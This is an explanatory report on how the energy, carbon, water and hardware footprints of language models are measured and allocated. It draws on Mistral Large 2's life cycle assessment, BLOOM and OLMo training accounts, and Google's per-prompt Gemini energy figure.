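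The French standards body AFNOR published Spec 2314, its framework for "frugal AI", in 2024. The framework divides the life of an AI system into phases, and an assessor can cover only some of them, so two studies can both follow Spec 2314 but cover different phases. For example, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a study of a model trained on the French supercomputer Jean Zay, covers the phases from data preparation to validation and leaves inference to a later report. European standards bodies have been drafting their own frugal AI standard since autumn 2024.

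IEEE, the engineering association, was still drafting its standard, P7100, in autumn 2025, according to ETSI. One of its aims is to separate AI use from other computing on shared infrastructure. The hall example avoids this problem because the hall contains only AI, but a university cluster may run climate simulations and language models on the same GPUs. An assessor has to subtract the simulations' share before dividing the rest among models, and a mistake there affects every model's figure.

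ETSI and the SCI also disagree on how to calculate emissions from electricity. A location-based figure uses the local grid's average emissions, while a market-based figure uses a company's clean power contracts. ETSI prefers market-based data where the assessor has it, and the SCI forbids it. On a grid that emits 350 g of CO₂ per kWh, roughly Germany's level, A's 765 MWh comes to 268 tonnes of CO₂ under the SCI. Under ETSI's rule, the figure could be close to zero if the operator had bought enough wind power.

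### Dividing the emissions from making the hardware

Embodied emissions arise before any model runs, so no meter can record them. The SCI assigns them to software by time and by share of the machine:

M = TE × (TiR / EL) × (RR / ToR)

TE is the device's total embodied emissions, TiR the time the software reserved it, EL its expected lifespan, RR the resources reserved and ToR the resources available. If making a server caused 1,000 kg of emissions and the server lasts four years, using the whole machine for one hour accounts for about 28.5 g, and using half of it for an hour accounts for half that.

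As with energy, idle machines complicate the allocation. In the hall, this formula assigns 50% of the month's embodied emissions to A and 30% to B, and leaves 20% unassigned unless B had reserved the spare machines. Llopis-Garcia instead divides by the share of the serving fleet's capacity that is busy, which spreads the emissions of idle hours over working hours. At 80% busy, the example server would be assigned about 36 g per working hour.

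The lifespan is an estimate until the operator retires the machine. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (2026) assumes four years for GPUs. If the operator replaces the server after three, each hour should have been assigned 38 g, and the figure for every model that ran on it earlier is too low.

The manufacturing total is uncertain too, because few hardware makers publish assessments of their products. Estimates of the embodied share of a data centre's lifecycle emissions range from around 10% to over 60%, according to the Green Software Foundation.

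### What Mistral measured

In July 2025 the French company Mistral AI published an assessment of its largest model at the time, Mistral Large 2. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with support from ADEME, France's ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), the study follows AFNOR's frugal AI method and complies with ISO 14040 and 14044.

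The main results use two functional units. The first is the model "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage", with a footprint of 20.4 kilotonnes of CO₂ equivalent, 281,000 cubic metres of water, and depletion of minerals and metals equal to 660 kg of antimony, the reference metal for that measure. The second is one 400-token response from Mistral's assistant Le Chat, with a footprint of 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent, 45 mL of water and 0.16 mg of antimony equivalent, excluding the user's device.

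Mistral also published a chart of the boundary, with each stage's share of the impacts. Willison (2025), in *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, a blog post that borrows Mistral's title, set it out in words:

| Stage | Emissions | Water | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the model | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Building the data centre | under 1% | under 1% | 1.5% |
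| Making, moving and scrapping servers | 11% | 5% | 61% |
| Power and water for training and inference | 85.5% | 91% | 29% |
| Network traffic | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Users' equipment | 3% | 2% | 7% |

The study's boundary includes hardware manufacturing, processors and cooling, and leaves out only the indirect effects of what people do with the model. The allocation of embodied impacts matters most for the materials figure. Doubling the server time assigned to the model, with the same electricity and water use, would add about 11% to its total emissions but about 61% to the materials figure. The data on embodied impacts are also the weakest in the study, because no reliable inventory of a GPU's manufacturing impacts existed and the assessors had to approximate. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) calls on chip suppliers such as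 Nvidia to disclose more.

The published results include no allocation rule. Readers can't tell how the assessors divided servers that several models shared, whether they counted idle machines, or what lifespan they assumed for the hardware. Under ISO 14044, a report for outside readers should document and justify its allocation procedures, so the reviewers may well have seen these details even though the public can't check them.

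It is unclear what the 20.4 kilotonnes covers. Mistral introduces it as the footprint of "training" but refers to 18 months of usage in the same sentence. The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* describes it as training plus operation, while *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials* describes it as training alone. The dates don't resolve this. Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, so the public could have used it for only about six months by January 2025, and the 18 months may include development. If the chart is a breakdown of the 20.4 kilotonnes, the total must include use, because the chart counts users' requests and devices. It seems more likely that the total does include use.

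On that reading, the two results together set an upper limit on how many responses the model had generated. Subtracting the 3% for users' equipment leaves 19.8 kilotonnes. At 1.14 g each, about 17 billion responses would account for all of it and leave nothing for training, so the true number must be lower.

Mistral recommends three indicators: the total impact of training, the impact of a response, and inference's share of the life cycle total. It suggests making the training and response figures mandatory and the inference share optional, and it did not publish that share for Large 2. The chart combines training and inference in one 85.5% block, which frustrated Willison. If Mistral had reported, for example, that half of the 20.4 kilotonnes came from inference, anyone could have calculated that the model had produced roughly nine billion responses.

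Mistral calls the response figure "marginal". Strictly, a marginal figure would cover only the extra impact of one more response, which wouldn't include making a server that already exists. But Mistral includes manufacturing, so the figure is closer to an average over responses, with training left out.

### Spreading training over responses

Some users of a model will want one figure that includes training. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* has a formula that adds the cost of inference, a time-based share of the hardware's manufacturing, and the cost of training and experimentation divided by the number of inferences the model performs in its lifetime. For energy alone, it reduces to:

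energy per response = e + T / N

Here e is the energy to serve one response, T the energy of training and experimentation, and N the number of responses over the model's life. Suppose model A is assigned the fully shared figure of 765 MWh when it leaves the hall after training, and serving one response then takes 0.3 Wh.

| Lifetime responses | Training energy per response (Wh) | Total per response (Wh) | Training's share |
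|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 76.5 | 76.8 | 99.6% |
| 100 million | 7.65 | 7.95 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.77 | 1.07 | 72% |
| 10 billion | 0.08 | 0.38 | 20% |
| 100 billion | 0.01 | 0.31 | 2% |

The assumed number of responses affects the total energy per response far more than the allocation rule does. At a billion responses, replacing 765 MWh with 720 or 792 MWh changes the total by less than 5%, while raising the forecast to ten billion cuts it by almost two-thirds. At still higher volumes, the total approaches the 0.3 Wh used for serving, and neither choice matters much.

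*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses the same quantities to define a crossover point, when serving has used as much energy as training did. At ten million responses a day, model A would reach that point after 255 days.

N is unknown when a model launches, so Llopis-Garcia estimates it by multiplying the tokens the model serves per day by its expected months in service. If A served ten million responses a day for a year, each response would carry 0.21 Wh of training energy. If a better model replaced A after six months, each would carry 0.42 Wh. Llopis-Garcia also warns that the available daily volumes come from early in a model's life, which tends to make N too high and the training share too low.

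A wrong forecast also breaks the adding-up requirement. If A's developer planned for one billion responses and served ten billion, its customers would together have accounted for 7,650 MWh of training energy, ten times what the hall supplied. If it served only 100 million, 90% of the training energy would never appear in anyone's figures. The developer could correct this by recalculating each year, but the footprints customers see for past responses would then change.

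The assessor also has to decide what T includes. Llopis-Garcia counts only the final training runs and reports the rest of development on a separate line, because other research doesn't clearly belong to one model. By the estimates Llopis-Garcia cites, final runs account for 9.6% to 22.6% of companies' research and development computing. If A's energy use were divided the same way, including all research and development would raise T from 765 MWh to between about 3,400 and 8,000 MWh. The formula that includes experimentation suggests a T in that higher range, but it leaves the assessor to decide which experiments belonged to A.

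Dividing training energy by tokens instead of responses changes how much each response is assigned. Llopis-Garcia divides it by all billed tokens, including those in the prompt. A 400-token answer to a 100-token question has 500 billed tokens, while a 400-token answer about a 9,600-token document has 10,000 and is assigned 20 times as much training energy. ETSI's suggested functional unit for text counts prompt tokens, generated tokens and "thinking" tokens separately, which at least makes such differences visible.

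With Mistral's figures, the training emissions attributed to each response depend heavily on how many responses the model gives in its lifetime. If the 20.4 kilotonnes were all from training, they would add 20.4 g to the 1.14 g for each response over a lifetime of one billion responses, 2 g over ten billion, and 0.2 g over 100 billion.

Even Mistral can't count all the responses, because it published the model's weights and other people can run copies on their own machines. ETSI recommends allocating a foundation model's training by estimated inference volumes and by the number of models that others derive from it, and suggests looking at downloads. Downloads are a poor guide to use, since one copy might answer ten questions and another ten million. ETSI urges caution because growing use will change inference volumes significantly.

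It seems better to publish the impacts of training and serving and the number of responses to date as separate figures, so that readers can do the division themselves. ETSI already requires assessors to report the training impact separately. Neither Mistral's assessment nor Google's figure for a single prompt includes the number of responses, and *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) gives this as one reason why nobody can compare the two companies' numbers.

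## Training on an institution's own cluster: BLOOM and OLMo

Mistral's readers can't see how the assessors divided the servers that several models shared, but the researchers who assessed BLOOM published that step because the public institute that runs the supercomputer let them measure it. BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). BigScience, a year-long workshop of more than a thousand researchers, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Access to the meters removed most of the guesswork about electricity, but the researchers still had to decide how much of it to attribute to BLOOM and whether to include hardware manufacturing, and those decisions doubled the model's footprint.

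### What BLOOM's figure contains

BLOOM's final training run used 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 118 days, a total of 1,082,990 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, estimated the run's emissions in three parts.

"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" calculates the dynamic energy of the training run by multiplying the GPU-hours by 400 watts, the chip's rated maximum, because the GPUs' power could not be tracked for the whole run. The result was 433,196 kWh. The paper justifies using the rated maximum on the grounds that the GPUs were busy nearly 100% of the time. It leaves out the servers' CPUs, which it says use about a fortieth as much energy as the GPUs. At the French grid's average of 57 g of CO₂ equivalent per kWh, the dynamic energy produced 24.7 tonnes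 of emissions.

For the second part, the researchers ran experiments on the section of Jean Zay that holds the A100s. It drew 27 kW with the servers off and the network, storage and cooling on. Switching on the servers but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training BLOOM added another 109 kW, for a total of 200 kW. The researchers attributed the first two amounts, 91 kW, to BLOOM for all 2,820 hours of training, which added 256,646 kWh and 14.6 tonnes.

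*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM* uses "idle consumption" to mean the baseline energy of machines that were working on BLOOM, plus network and building overhead. It excludes the hours when the A100s had no job. The paper uses this method instead of PUE because PUE treats a server's baseline as computing energy. Multiplying dynamic energy by PUE would have covered the cooling but left out the servers' 64 kW baseline.

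The third part is the emissions from making the hardware. Luccioni and colleagues used 2,500 kg for each server, the figure for a similar model from the same maker, and a lower bound of 150 kg for each GPU. They spread these emissions over six years at 85% average use, so each hour of use also includes a share of the manufacturing emissions for idle hours.

| Part | Energy (MWh) | Emissions (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Share of emissions |
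|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic energy | 433 | 24.7 | 49% |
| Baseline and infrastructure | 257 | 14.6 | 29% |
| Making the hardware | – | 11.2 | 22% |
| Total | 690 | 50.5 | 100% |

Under a dynamic-only rule, BLOOM's footprint is 24.7 tonnes. The same figure appears in Hugging Face's *Add carbon emissions metadata*, an edit to the model's download page, so someone who reads only that page sees less than half of the footprint the researchers found.

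### Some of the energy appears twice

The two energy parts overlap. A GPU's rated 400 watts already include what the chip draws at rest, and the 64 kW for idle servers counts that draw again. The researchers measured the section's total draw at 200 kW, which comes to 564 MWh over 2,820 hours, but the two parts add up to 690 MWh, or 22% more. The measured dynamic power, 109 kW, gives only 307 MWh of dynamic energy over the same hours.

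A strict dynamic-only figure would therefore be about 17.5 tonnes, and the full footprint about 43 tonnes instead of 50.5. This assumes that 200 kW was typical of the whole run, but Luccioni and colleagues made the same assumption when they counted 91 kW for every hour. Applying ISO 14044's requirement that the shares add up to the total would have revealed the problem.

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first models of that name, gives 27 tonnes as another total for BLOOM's training run, calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by rated power and PUE.

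| What the figure counts | BLOOM's emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Measured dynamic power only | 17.5 |
| GPU-hours at rated power | 24.7 |
| The same, multiplied by PUE (*LLaMA*) | 27 |
| The same, multiplied by a PUE of 1.2 (Luccioni and colleagues) | 30 |
| Rated power, baseline, infrastructure and hardware | 50.5 |
| An outside estimate without the true location | 220 |

The last row comes from *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which estimates emissions from public information. It had to assume where BLOOM was trained and what electricity it used, and the assumption was wrong. An error about the grid can thus be larger than any disagreement about allocation. Reporting energy, as the AI Act requires, avoids that error. Ranking models by energy instead of emissions can also reverse their order. BLOOM used 433 MWh and OPT, a Meta model of almost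 the same size, used 324 MWh, but BLOOM emitted about 25 tonnes and OPT 70.

The researchers could measure much less when they moved to a rented machine. They served BLOOM for 18 days on 16 GPUs in Google's cloud, where it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh, or about 4 Wh per request. They had no access to the platform's meters, so they looked for ten-minute intervals with almost no requests and found that the machine still used about 0.28 kWh in each. They concluded that keeping the model in memory took roughly three-quarters of the energy.

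### How the Allen Institute measured OLMo

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, builds the OLMo family of open models. Its researchers measured GPU power, which is better than relying on a rating. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) logged the power of the GPUs in one server several times a second throughout each run, then multiplied by the number of servers. Each server held eight Nvidia H100s, the generation after the A100.

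A GPU's rated power is a poor substitute for its measured power. The logs show that each GPU drew over 600 of its rated 700 watts while the model was training, but just over 100 watts whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model. The reports on Meta's Llama models assumed 100% of rated power throughout.

The institute trained most of these models on a Texas cluster hosted by Cirrascale, so it relied on the data centre for the PUE. The data centre gave a range of 1.1 to 1.2, depending on how busy it was, and the researchers used 1.2. They measured only the GPUs and not the rest of the server, so they describe their energy figures as a lower bound.

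The final runs used 913 MWh and produced 312 tonnes of emissions. Development (failed runs, tests of settings and small trial models) took 813 runs, which used another 459 MWh, about half as much again, and produced 159 tonnes.

Hardware manufacture added 22 tonnes to OLMo's emissions, for a total of 493. Because they lacked data from Nvidia, the researchers used the BLOOM estimate of 3,700 kg for a server with eight A100s. They spread it over four years with no allowance for idle time, which gives 13 g per GPU-hour, compared with about 10 g for BLOOM. Manufacture is still a smaller share of OLMo's emissions (4%) than of BLOOM's (22%), mainly because OLMo's Texas electricity supplier emits nearly six times as much per kWh as the French grid.

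A year later the institute changed its method. For the Olmo 3 models, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) multiplied GPU energy by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, and then by a PUE of 1.2. The 1.74 is an outside estimate, not a measurement of the institute's own servers. Applying it to the 2025 results would raise 913 MWh to about 1,590 MWh from the same sensor readings. It also assumes that the other equipment draws power in proportion to the GPUs, which seems doubtful when the GPUs are waiting and the fans, processors and network stay on.

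### Development now outweighs the final runs

Olmo 3 used 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82% of them for development. The emissions figures imply about 8,300 MWh for development and 1,947 MWh for the final runs.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similar pattern on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer. It reports about 2 million GPU-hours for the training runs its developers logged and 9 million for the whole project. At an assumed 560 watts per GPU module, those come to 1.1 GWh and 5 GWh.

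The oldest comparison is Noor, a family of Arabic models trained partly on the developer's own cluster. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026), which began as a 2022 workshop paper, reports 10.7 MWh for research and 41.6 MWh for main training.

| Project | Final or logged runs (MWh) | Everything else (MWh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor | 41.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| BLOOM | 433 | 730 | 1.7 |
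| OLMo, 2025 study | 913 | 459 | 0.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 1,947 | 8,300 | 4.3 |
| Apertus 1.5 | 1,100 | 3,900 | 3.5 |

The MWh figures were calculated under different rules, so comparing the ratios is safer. The ratios are still rough, because the Apertus logs omit some production work and the "everything else" category for BLOOM includes models that BigScience released.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra stages of modern training. For Olmo 3, development accounted for 68.5% of the GPU-hours in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It accounted for over 91% in every later stage, because researchers try many candidates for each short final run. The explanation is plausible, but the increase is a little larger than they say, because they put the 2025 share at about half of all compute, whereas it was 41% of GPU-hours and a third of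 the energy in the 2025 figures.

Development also outweighs final runs at large companies, as the research group Epoch AI finds.

The 8,300 MWh still excludes the energy used to generate synthetic data. The institute used 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US supercomputer, to write training examples for Olmo 3. Its estimate for this work comes to about 2,030 MWh, slightly more than all the final runs used, but it assumes that Frontier has the same overheads as the Texas cluster.

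### Who should carry the failed runs

One option is to attribute the compute and energy used in experiments to the released model, because it would not exist in that form without them. Luccioni and colleagues say that the smaller BigScience models helped them choose BLOOM's architecture. For Olmo 3, a figure that covered only the final runs would understate the impact about fivefold. Morrison and colleagues also reject the claim that such accounting is impractical, since they did it for a project with several stages and models.

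Experiments aren't labelled with the model they served, so their energy is hard to attribute. BigScience released some of its trial models, including versions of BLOOM with about one and three billion parameters. If their energy is included in the large model's total and also reported separately, the same electricity is counted twice. Runs counted as final can also include development work. The 913 MWh of "final" OLMo runs include 84 MWh for six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those as development raises the ratio of development to final energy from 50% to 66%.

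Lessons from experiments, such as which data to use or how performance grows with size, also help later models, so it seems reasonable to assign those models part of the energy. If half of Olmo 3's development energy were assigned to the next Olmo family, Olmo 3's total would fall from about 10,250 MWh to 6,100 MWh. But nobody knows at release which results a later model will use, and a developer could keep assigning the energy of its failed experiments to a successor that it never releases.

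If a laboratory reports one yearly energy total for all its research, it doesn't have to allocate that energy among models, and an auditor could compare the total with the electricity bill. The total is no use to an official who needs a number for one model. The European Commission excludes exploratory runs from a model's compute total, but the AI Act's form has no such instruction for energy.

It would probably be most informative to report the final runs with the model and development separately, with a list of the models that development served. Morrison and colleagues ask developers to report at least a multiplier, such as development using four times as much energy as the final run. That would be an improvement, but a multiplier is easy to misread. A laboratory that ran the same experiments but trained its final model for twice as long would halve its multiplier while using more energy.

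### Who carries the base model

Olmo 3 shows the same problem later in a model's development. The institute trained a base model with 32 billion parameters and made two models from it. Think writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. The shared stages used 1,515 MWh, Think's own stages 98 MWh and Instruct's 6 MWh.

| Rule for the shared 1,515 MWh | Think (MWh) | Instruct (MWh) | Sum (MWh) |
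|---|---|---|---|
| Each product carries all of it | 1,613 | 1,520 | 3,133 |
| The products split it equally | 856 | 763 | 1,619 |
| They split it in proportion to their own stages | 1,531 | 88 | 1,619 |
| Neither carries it | 98 | 6 | 104 |

The first rule suits a customer who wants to know how much energy it took to make Think, but the models' figures then add up to almost twice the energy the institute used. The last rule suits someone deciding whether to fine-tune an existing model, since the base model's energy has already been used. It makes derivatives appear to need almost no energy, and it is accurate only if the base model's own figure is published.

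The institute also has to choose which training stages to count as shared. It includes 25 MWh of training on worked-out reasoning because that training also improved Instruct's mathematics and code, but this stage used four times as much energy as all of Instruct's own stages combined.

An equal split stops working once outsiders make derivatives, because each new product would lower the figures for the others. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) suggest a more workable record in *Position*, a conference paper on open models. Each derivative would name its base model and report only the compute it added, and model-sharing sites would add up the compute for the whole family. This resembles the EU code's rule that a company modifying a model documents only the modification, except that the family total would be public.

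Raza and colleagues checked ten releases on Hugging Face, five of base models and five of derivatives. Four of the base model releases listed GPU-hours and one listed energy use. All five derivative releases named their base model, but none listed GPU-hours, energy use, emissions or water use.

Raza and colleagues also argue that derivatives can together use more compute than the base model. Their example is Llama 3, with 146 documented derivatives at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each, which they say add up to between half and three times the base model's 7.7 million GPU-hours. But even if all 146 had used 500 GPU-hours, the total would be 73,000, or about 1% of the base model's. Reaching half would take some 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. That many may exist, since most people who fine-tune a model never document it, but the example doesn't show that they do.

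The Olmo 3 data suggest that the larger omission is the experiments used to develop a derivative model. Developing the stages after the base model took about 1.64 million GPU-hours, more than the 1.28 million used for the final pretraining of both base models. A company that reports 6 MWh for its fine-tuned model may have used many times that on experiments to find the training recipe.

### What still holds on newer machines

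BLOOM's researchers could use rated power because pretraining keeps GPUs busy, and this assumption holds up fairly well. Olmo 3's pretraining drew 620–649 watts per GPU on H100s rated at 700. Using rated power doesn't work for later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which one group of GPUs generates trial answers and another updates the model from them. The second group waited about 75% of the time and drew 130–220 watts per GPU. For Olmo 3 Think, rated power would have overstated that group's GPU energy more than threefold.

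Estimating energy from rated power also fails for a mixed cluster. On the university cluster that Lei and colleagues monitored in early 2026, the GPUs used 41.6% of the energy they would have used at rated power for the whole month, so an estimate from the rating would have been 2.4 times the actual figure.

Metering also took little effort on that cluster, which the institution ran itself. The logging software used less than 0.05% of each server's processor capacity and produced 20 to 100 MB of compressed data per server per day. The software's power readings, like those in the 2025 OLMo study, covered only the GPUs.

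BLOOM's split between working and idle power should not be applied unchanged to newer servers. Baseline power was 37% of what BLOOM's A100 servers drew during training, excluding the network and cooling. The H100 server that Newkirk and colleagues tested had a baseline of 21% of its maximum power. The workloads differ, but the comparison suggests that a busy modern server wastes a smaller share of its power. Newer GPUs still draw extra power while they hold a program and wait. Lei and colleagues found this on all six types they tested, including the newer B200.

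Idle time on reserved machines remains the largest gap in these accounts. *Apertus 1.5* excludes it from both its 1.1 GWh figure and its project-wide figure of 5 GWh, along with the energy used by related Swiss projects that helped the model. The model also builds on Apertus 1.0, whose pretraining used roughly 5 GWh, so including that energy would about double even the project-wide figure.

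## Google's energy figure for a Gemini prompt

Google owns its chips, buildings and meters, and in August 2025 it published an energy figure measured on a live service. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), all Google employees, calculated in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, used 0.24 Wh of electricity in May 2025. This figure includes the energy used by idle reserved machines, which the BLOOM, OLMo and Apertus accounts leave out.

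### From the power supply to the prompt

Google measures power for each serving AI computer, which consists of one or more trays of accelerators (GPUs or similar chips that Google designs itself) and a host tray with the ordinary processor and memory that run them. It measures at the machine's power supply, so the reading covers the host as well as the accelerators.

To tie the readings to a model, Google lists every language model that the Gemini app uses, including supporting ones that classify, rank or route prompts. Its records show which jobs ran each model and which machines each job held. A model's energy is then

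E = Σ (P × t × PUE)

where P is a machine's average power in a given hour, t is how long the model held the machine, and the sum runs over all machines and hours. PUE is the campus's own figure, so cooling and other overhead are added in proportion to each machine's use. Google divides E by the number of prompts the model answered over a day or longer. Because this gives an average, Google doesn't have to split a server's power among the requests it handles at once.

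The time t includes hours when the machine is idle. Google keeps some machines in reserve for traffic spikes and failures, and others are briefly idle while it switches work between them. Each model's total includes the standby energy of the machines assigned to it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that Google reserves 1,000 AI computers for a model for one day. Each works for 20 hours at 5 kW and waits for 4 hours at 2.5 kW. Together they use 110 MWh, including 10 MWh of standby energy. Google's average PUE of 1.09 brings the total to 120 MWh, or 0.24 Wh per prompt if the model answers 500 million prompts. If only half as many prompts arrived and Google kept all the machines, each would work for 10 hours and wait for 14. The total would fall to 93 MWh, but the energy assigned to each prompt would rise to 0.37 Wh for the same work.

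Counting the energy of idle machines toward a model's total seems right for a company that decides how many machines to keep on standby. Elsworth and colleagues want the figure to encourage savings across the whole system, and a figure that left out idle machines would give no incentive to reduce their energy use. However, including them makes the energy attributed to a prompt depend partly on how many other people are using the service.

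Google subtracts idle energy from a total that already includes it, so a stricter or looser definition of "idle" would change the breakdown but not the 0.24 Wh figure.

Which machines are assigned to a model matters much more, as it did for model B and the spare machines in the hall example. Google's scheduling records determine this, but Elsworth and colleagues don't explain how they account for spare machines that aren't assigned to any model, or how they would split a job that also answered requests from another Google product.

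### Where the 0.24 Wh goes

Google also calculated a figure using what it calls the existing approach, which imitates a laboratory benchmark. The approach counts only the energy used by active accelerators, and only in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

| Component | All data centres (Wh) | Most efficient tenth (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Working accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
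| Host processor and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The comprehensive figure of 0.24 Wh is 2.4 times the 0.10 Wh given by the existing approach (the first entry in the right-hand column). The wider boundary explains only part of the difference. Moving from the best sites to the whole fleet raises accelerator energy from 0.10 to 0.14 Wh, and including the other three components adds the remaining 0.10 Wh.

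Idle machines add about 10% to the energy used by working ones. Llopis-Garcia puts the range at 7% to 13% after allowing for rounding in the published entries. This is low compared with the university cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, where idling used nearly half of the serving energy. Google attributes its low idling partly to software that moves models between machines in near real time as demand changes. A worldwide service probably also has steadier demand than a single university, so the 10% figure is believable.

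### What Google left out

Google excludes outside networks and users' devices because it doesn't control them. It also excludes the network inside its data centres, whose energy use it estimates to be negligible for a text prompt. Microsoft's researchers, however, include a 10% allowance for networking in their fleet estimate, according to Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*. That allowance comes from the specifications of an Nvidia reference system, not from measurements. Adding 10% to Google's figure would bring it to 0.26 Wh.

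The figure also excludes training and data storage. Google leaves training to future work, so readers cannot use the paper to calculate how much training energy to attribute to each prompt.

The figure covers text only. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reports that Savannah Goodman, who heads Google's advanced energy labs, told reporters that there was little consensus on how to measure even text generation and that text was the most consistent type of request. Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, suspects that Google omitted video because it uses a sizeable share of the energy. Google hasn't published the data needed to check this. But its method would also work easily for video, since video models also run as jobs on machines with power supplies.

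The water figure, 0.26 mL per prompt, includes cooling water at the data centre but not the water that power plants use. Mukherjee (2026) raises this objection in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*. The omission is large, since Llopis-Garcia finds that electricity generation accounts for at least 69% of the water in every region with data for both.

### Which prompt is the median one

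Google's published "median" of 0.24 Wh per prompt is the average for one model, not a measurement of a single prompt. To choose the model, Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt and counts prompts from the lowest-ranked model upward until it reaches half of the day's total. Elsworth and colleagues don't name the model this method selects, so readers can't attribute the figure to a particular version of Gemini.

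This construction has some odd effects. Suppose the app used three models:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 45% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 35% | 0.24 |
| Heavy | 20% | 2.00 |

The published figure would be 0.24 Wh, and the mean over all prompts would be 0.53 Wh. Doubling the heavy model's energy would not change the published figure. If Google moved 6% of prompts from the middle model to the light one, the published figure would fall by 58%, to 0.10 Wh, but the service's energy use would fall by less than 2%.

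Google reports that the median energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and it attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. The causes it lists include smaller models distilled from larger ones, so some of the fall may have occurred because a smaller model now handles the median prompt. That would save energy on the prompts that moved, but we couldn't infer from it how energy use changed for the rest.

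Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, and the size of that group changes a lot over time. These prompts are very long or go to models that few people use. They would skew a mean, making it unrepresentative of a typical user. According to MIT Technology Review's *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave the example of feeding dozens of books into Gemini and asking for a detailed synopsis, which would probably take more energy than the median prompt.

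This defence is good for readers who want to know about their own short chats, but not for anyone who wants a total, because multiplying a median by the number of prompts doesn't give the energy the service used. Garland and Heneghan simulated six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, and found a median of 0.30 Wh and a mean of 0.80 Wh, with the top 10% of requests using 58% of the energy. They estimated that a university with 20,000 students uses about 17 MWh a year on AI requests. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of visible prompts would give only about 5 MWh, partly because of the long requests and partly because software agents make many extra calls for one prompt.

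*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a billion ordinary queries a day would take about 0.7 GWh. If a tenth of them were long reasoning queries, the total would be 1.7 GWh, even though the median query would still be a short one. That mix of requests is an assumption, and the paper's ratio of 2.7 between mean and median probably doesn't transfer to Google. Google's published figure is an average for the middle model that already includes long prompts to it, so the figure leaves out only the heavier models. It still clearly understates the average energy per prompt across all models.

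Joshi argues that Google could easily have published the range and the mean as well. That seems right, because the method calculates an average for every model to find the median. Publishing those averages with each model's share of prompts would let anyone calculate the mean. It would also reveal how Google routes its traffic, which may be why Google hasn't published them.

### The carbon figure

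Elsworth and colleagues put the median prompt's emissions at 0.03 g of CO₂ equivalent, of which 0.023 g comes from electricity and 0.010 g mostly from making the hardware. The electricity figure is market-based, so it accounts for Google's clean-power purchases. Google's 2024 emission factor was 94 g per kWh with those purchases and 345 g per kWh without them. At 345 g per kWh, the prompt's 0.24 Wh causes 0.083 g of emissions, which raises the total to 0.093 g, nearly three times the published figure.

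The choice of emissions factor also affects the trend. Google reports that electricity emissions per prompt fell 47-fold in a year. Its market-based factor fell by 30% between 2023 and 2024, but the factor for the local grids fell by only 6%. With the local grids' factor, the reduction would be about 35-fold, nearly all of it from using less electricity.

Google follows the market-based method in the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and publishes both factors, so readers can redo the calculation. Garland and Heneghan object that clean-power certificates don't necessarily reduce emissions on the grid, because the effect depends on where and when the power is generated and whether the purchase led to new supply. The gap between the two methods' results is still growing. Google's electricity use rose 37% in 2025 while its electricity-related emissions fell 3%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends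 emissions, power use soaring* (2026). If the data-centre emissions factor followed the same trend, a prompt that used as much electricity as before would now be assigned about 29% less carbon, while its energy figure would stay the same.

### How much of the gap the boundary explains

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. He did not explain the method or say which energy uses the figure includes, so it can't be converted for comparison with Google's figure. Two other kinds of figure can be converted.

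Benchmarks of open models often count only the energy used by GPUs. *ML.ENERGY*, one such project, says in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) that accelerators account for 50–70% of a data centre's power. Google's share, 58%, falls in that range. Multiplying a GPU-only figure by 1.72, Google's ratio of total to accelerator energy, makes it roughly comparable to Google's total.

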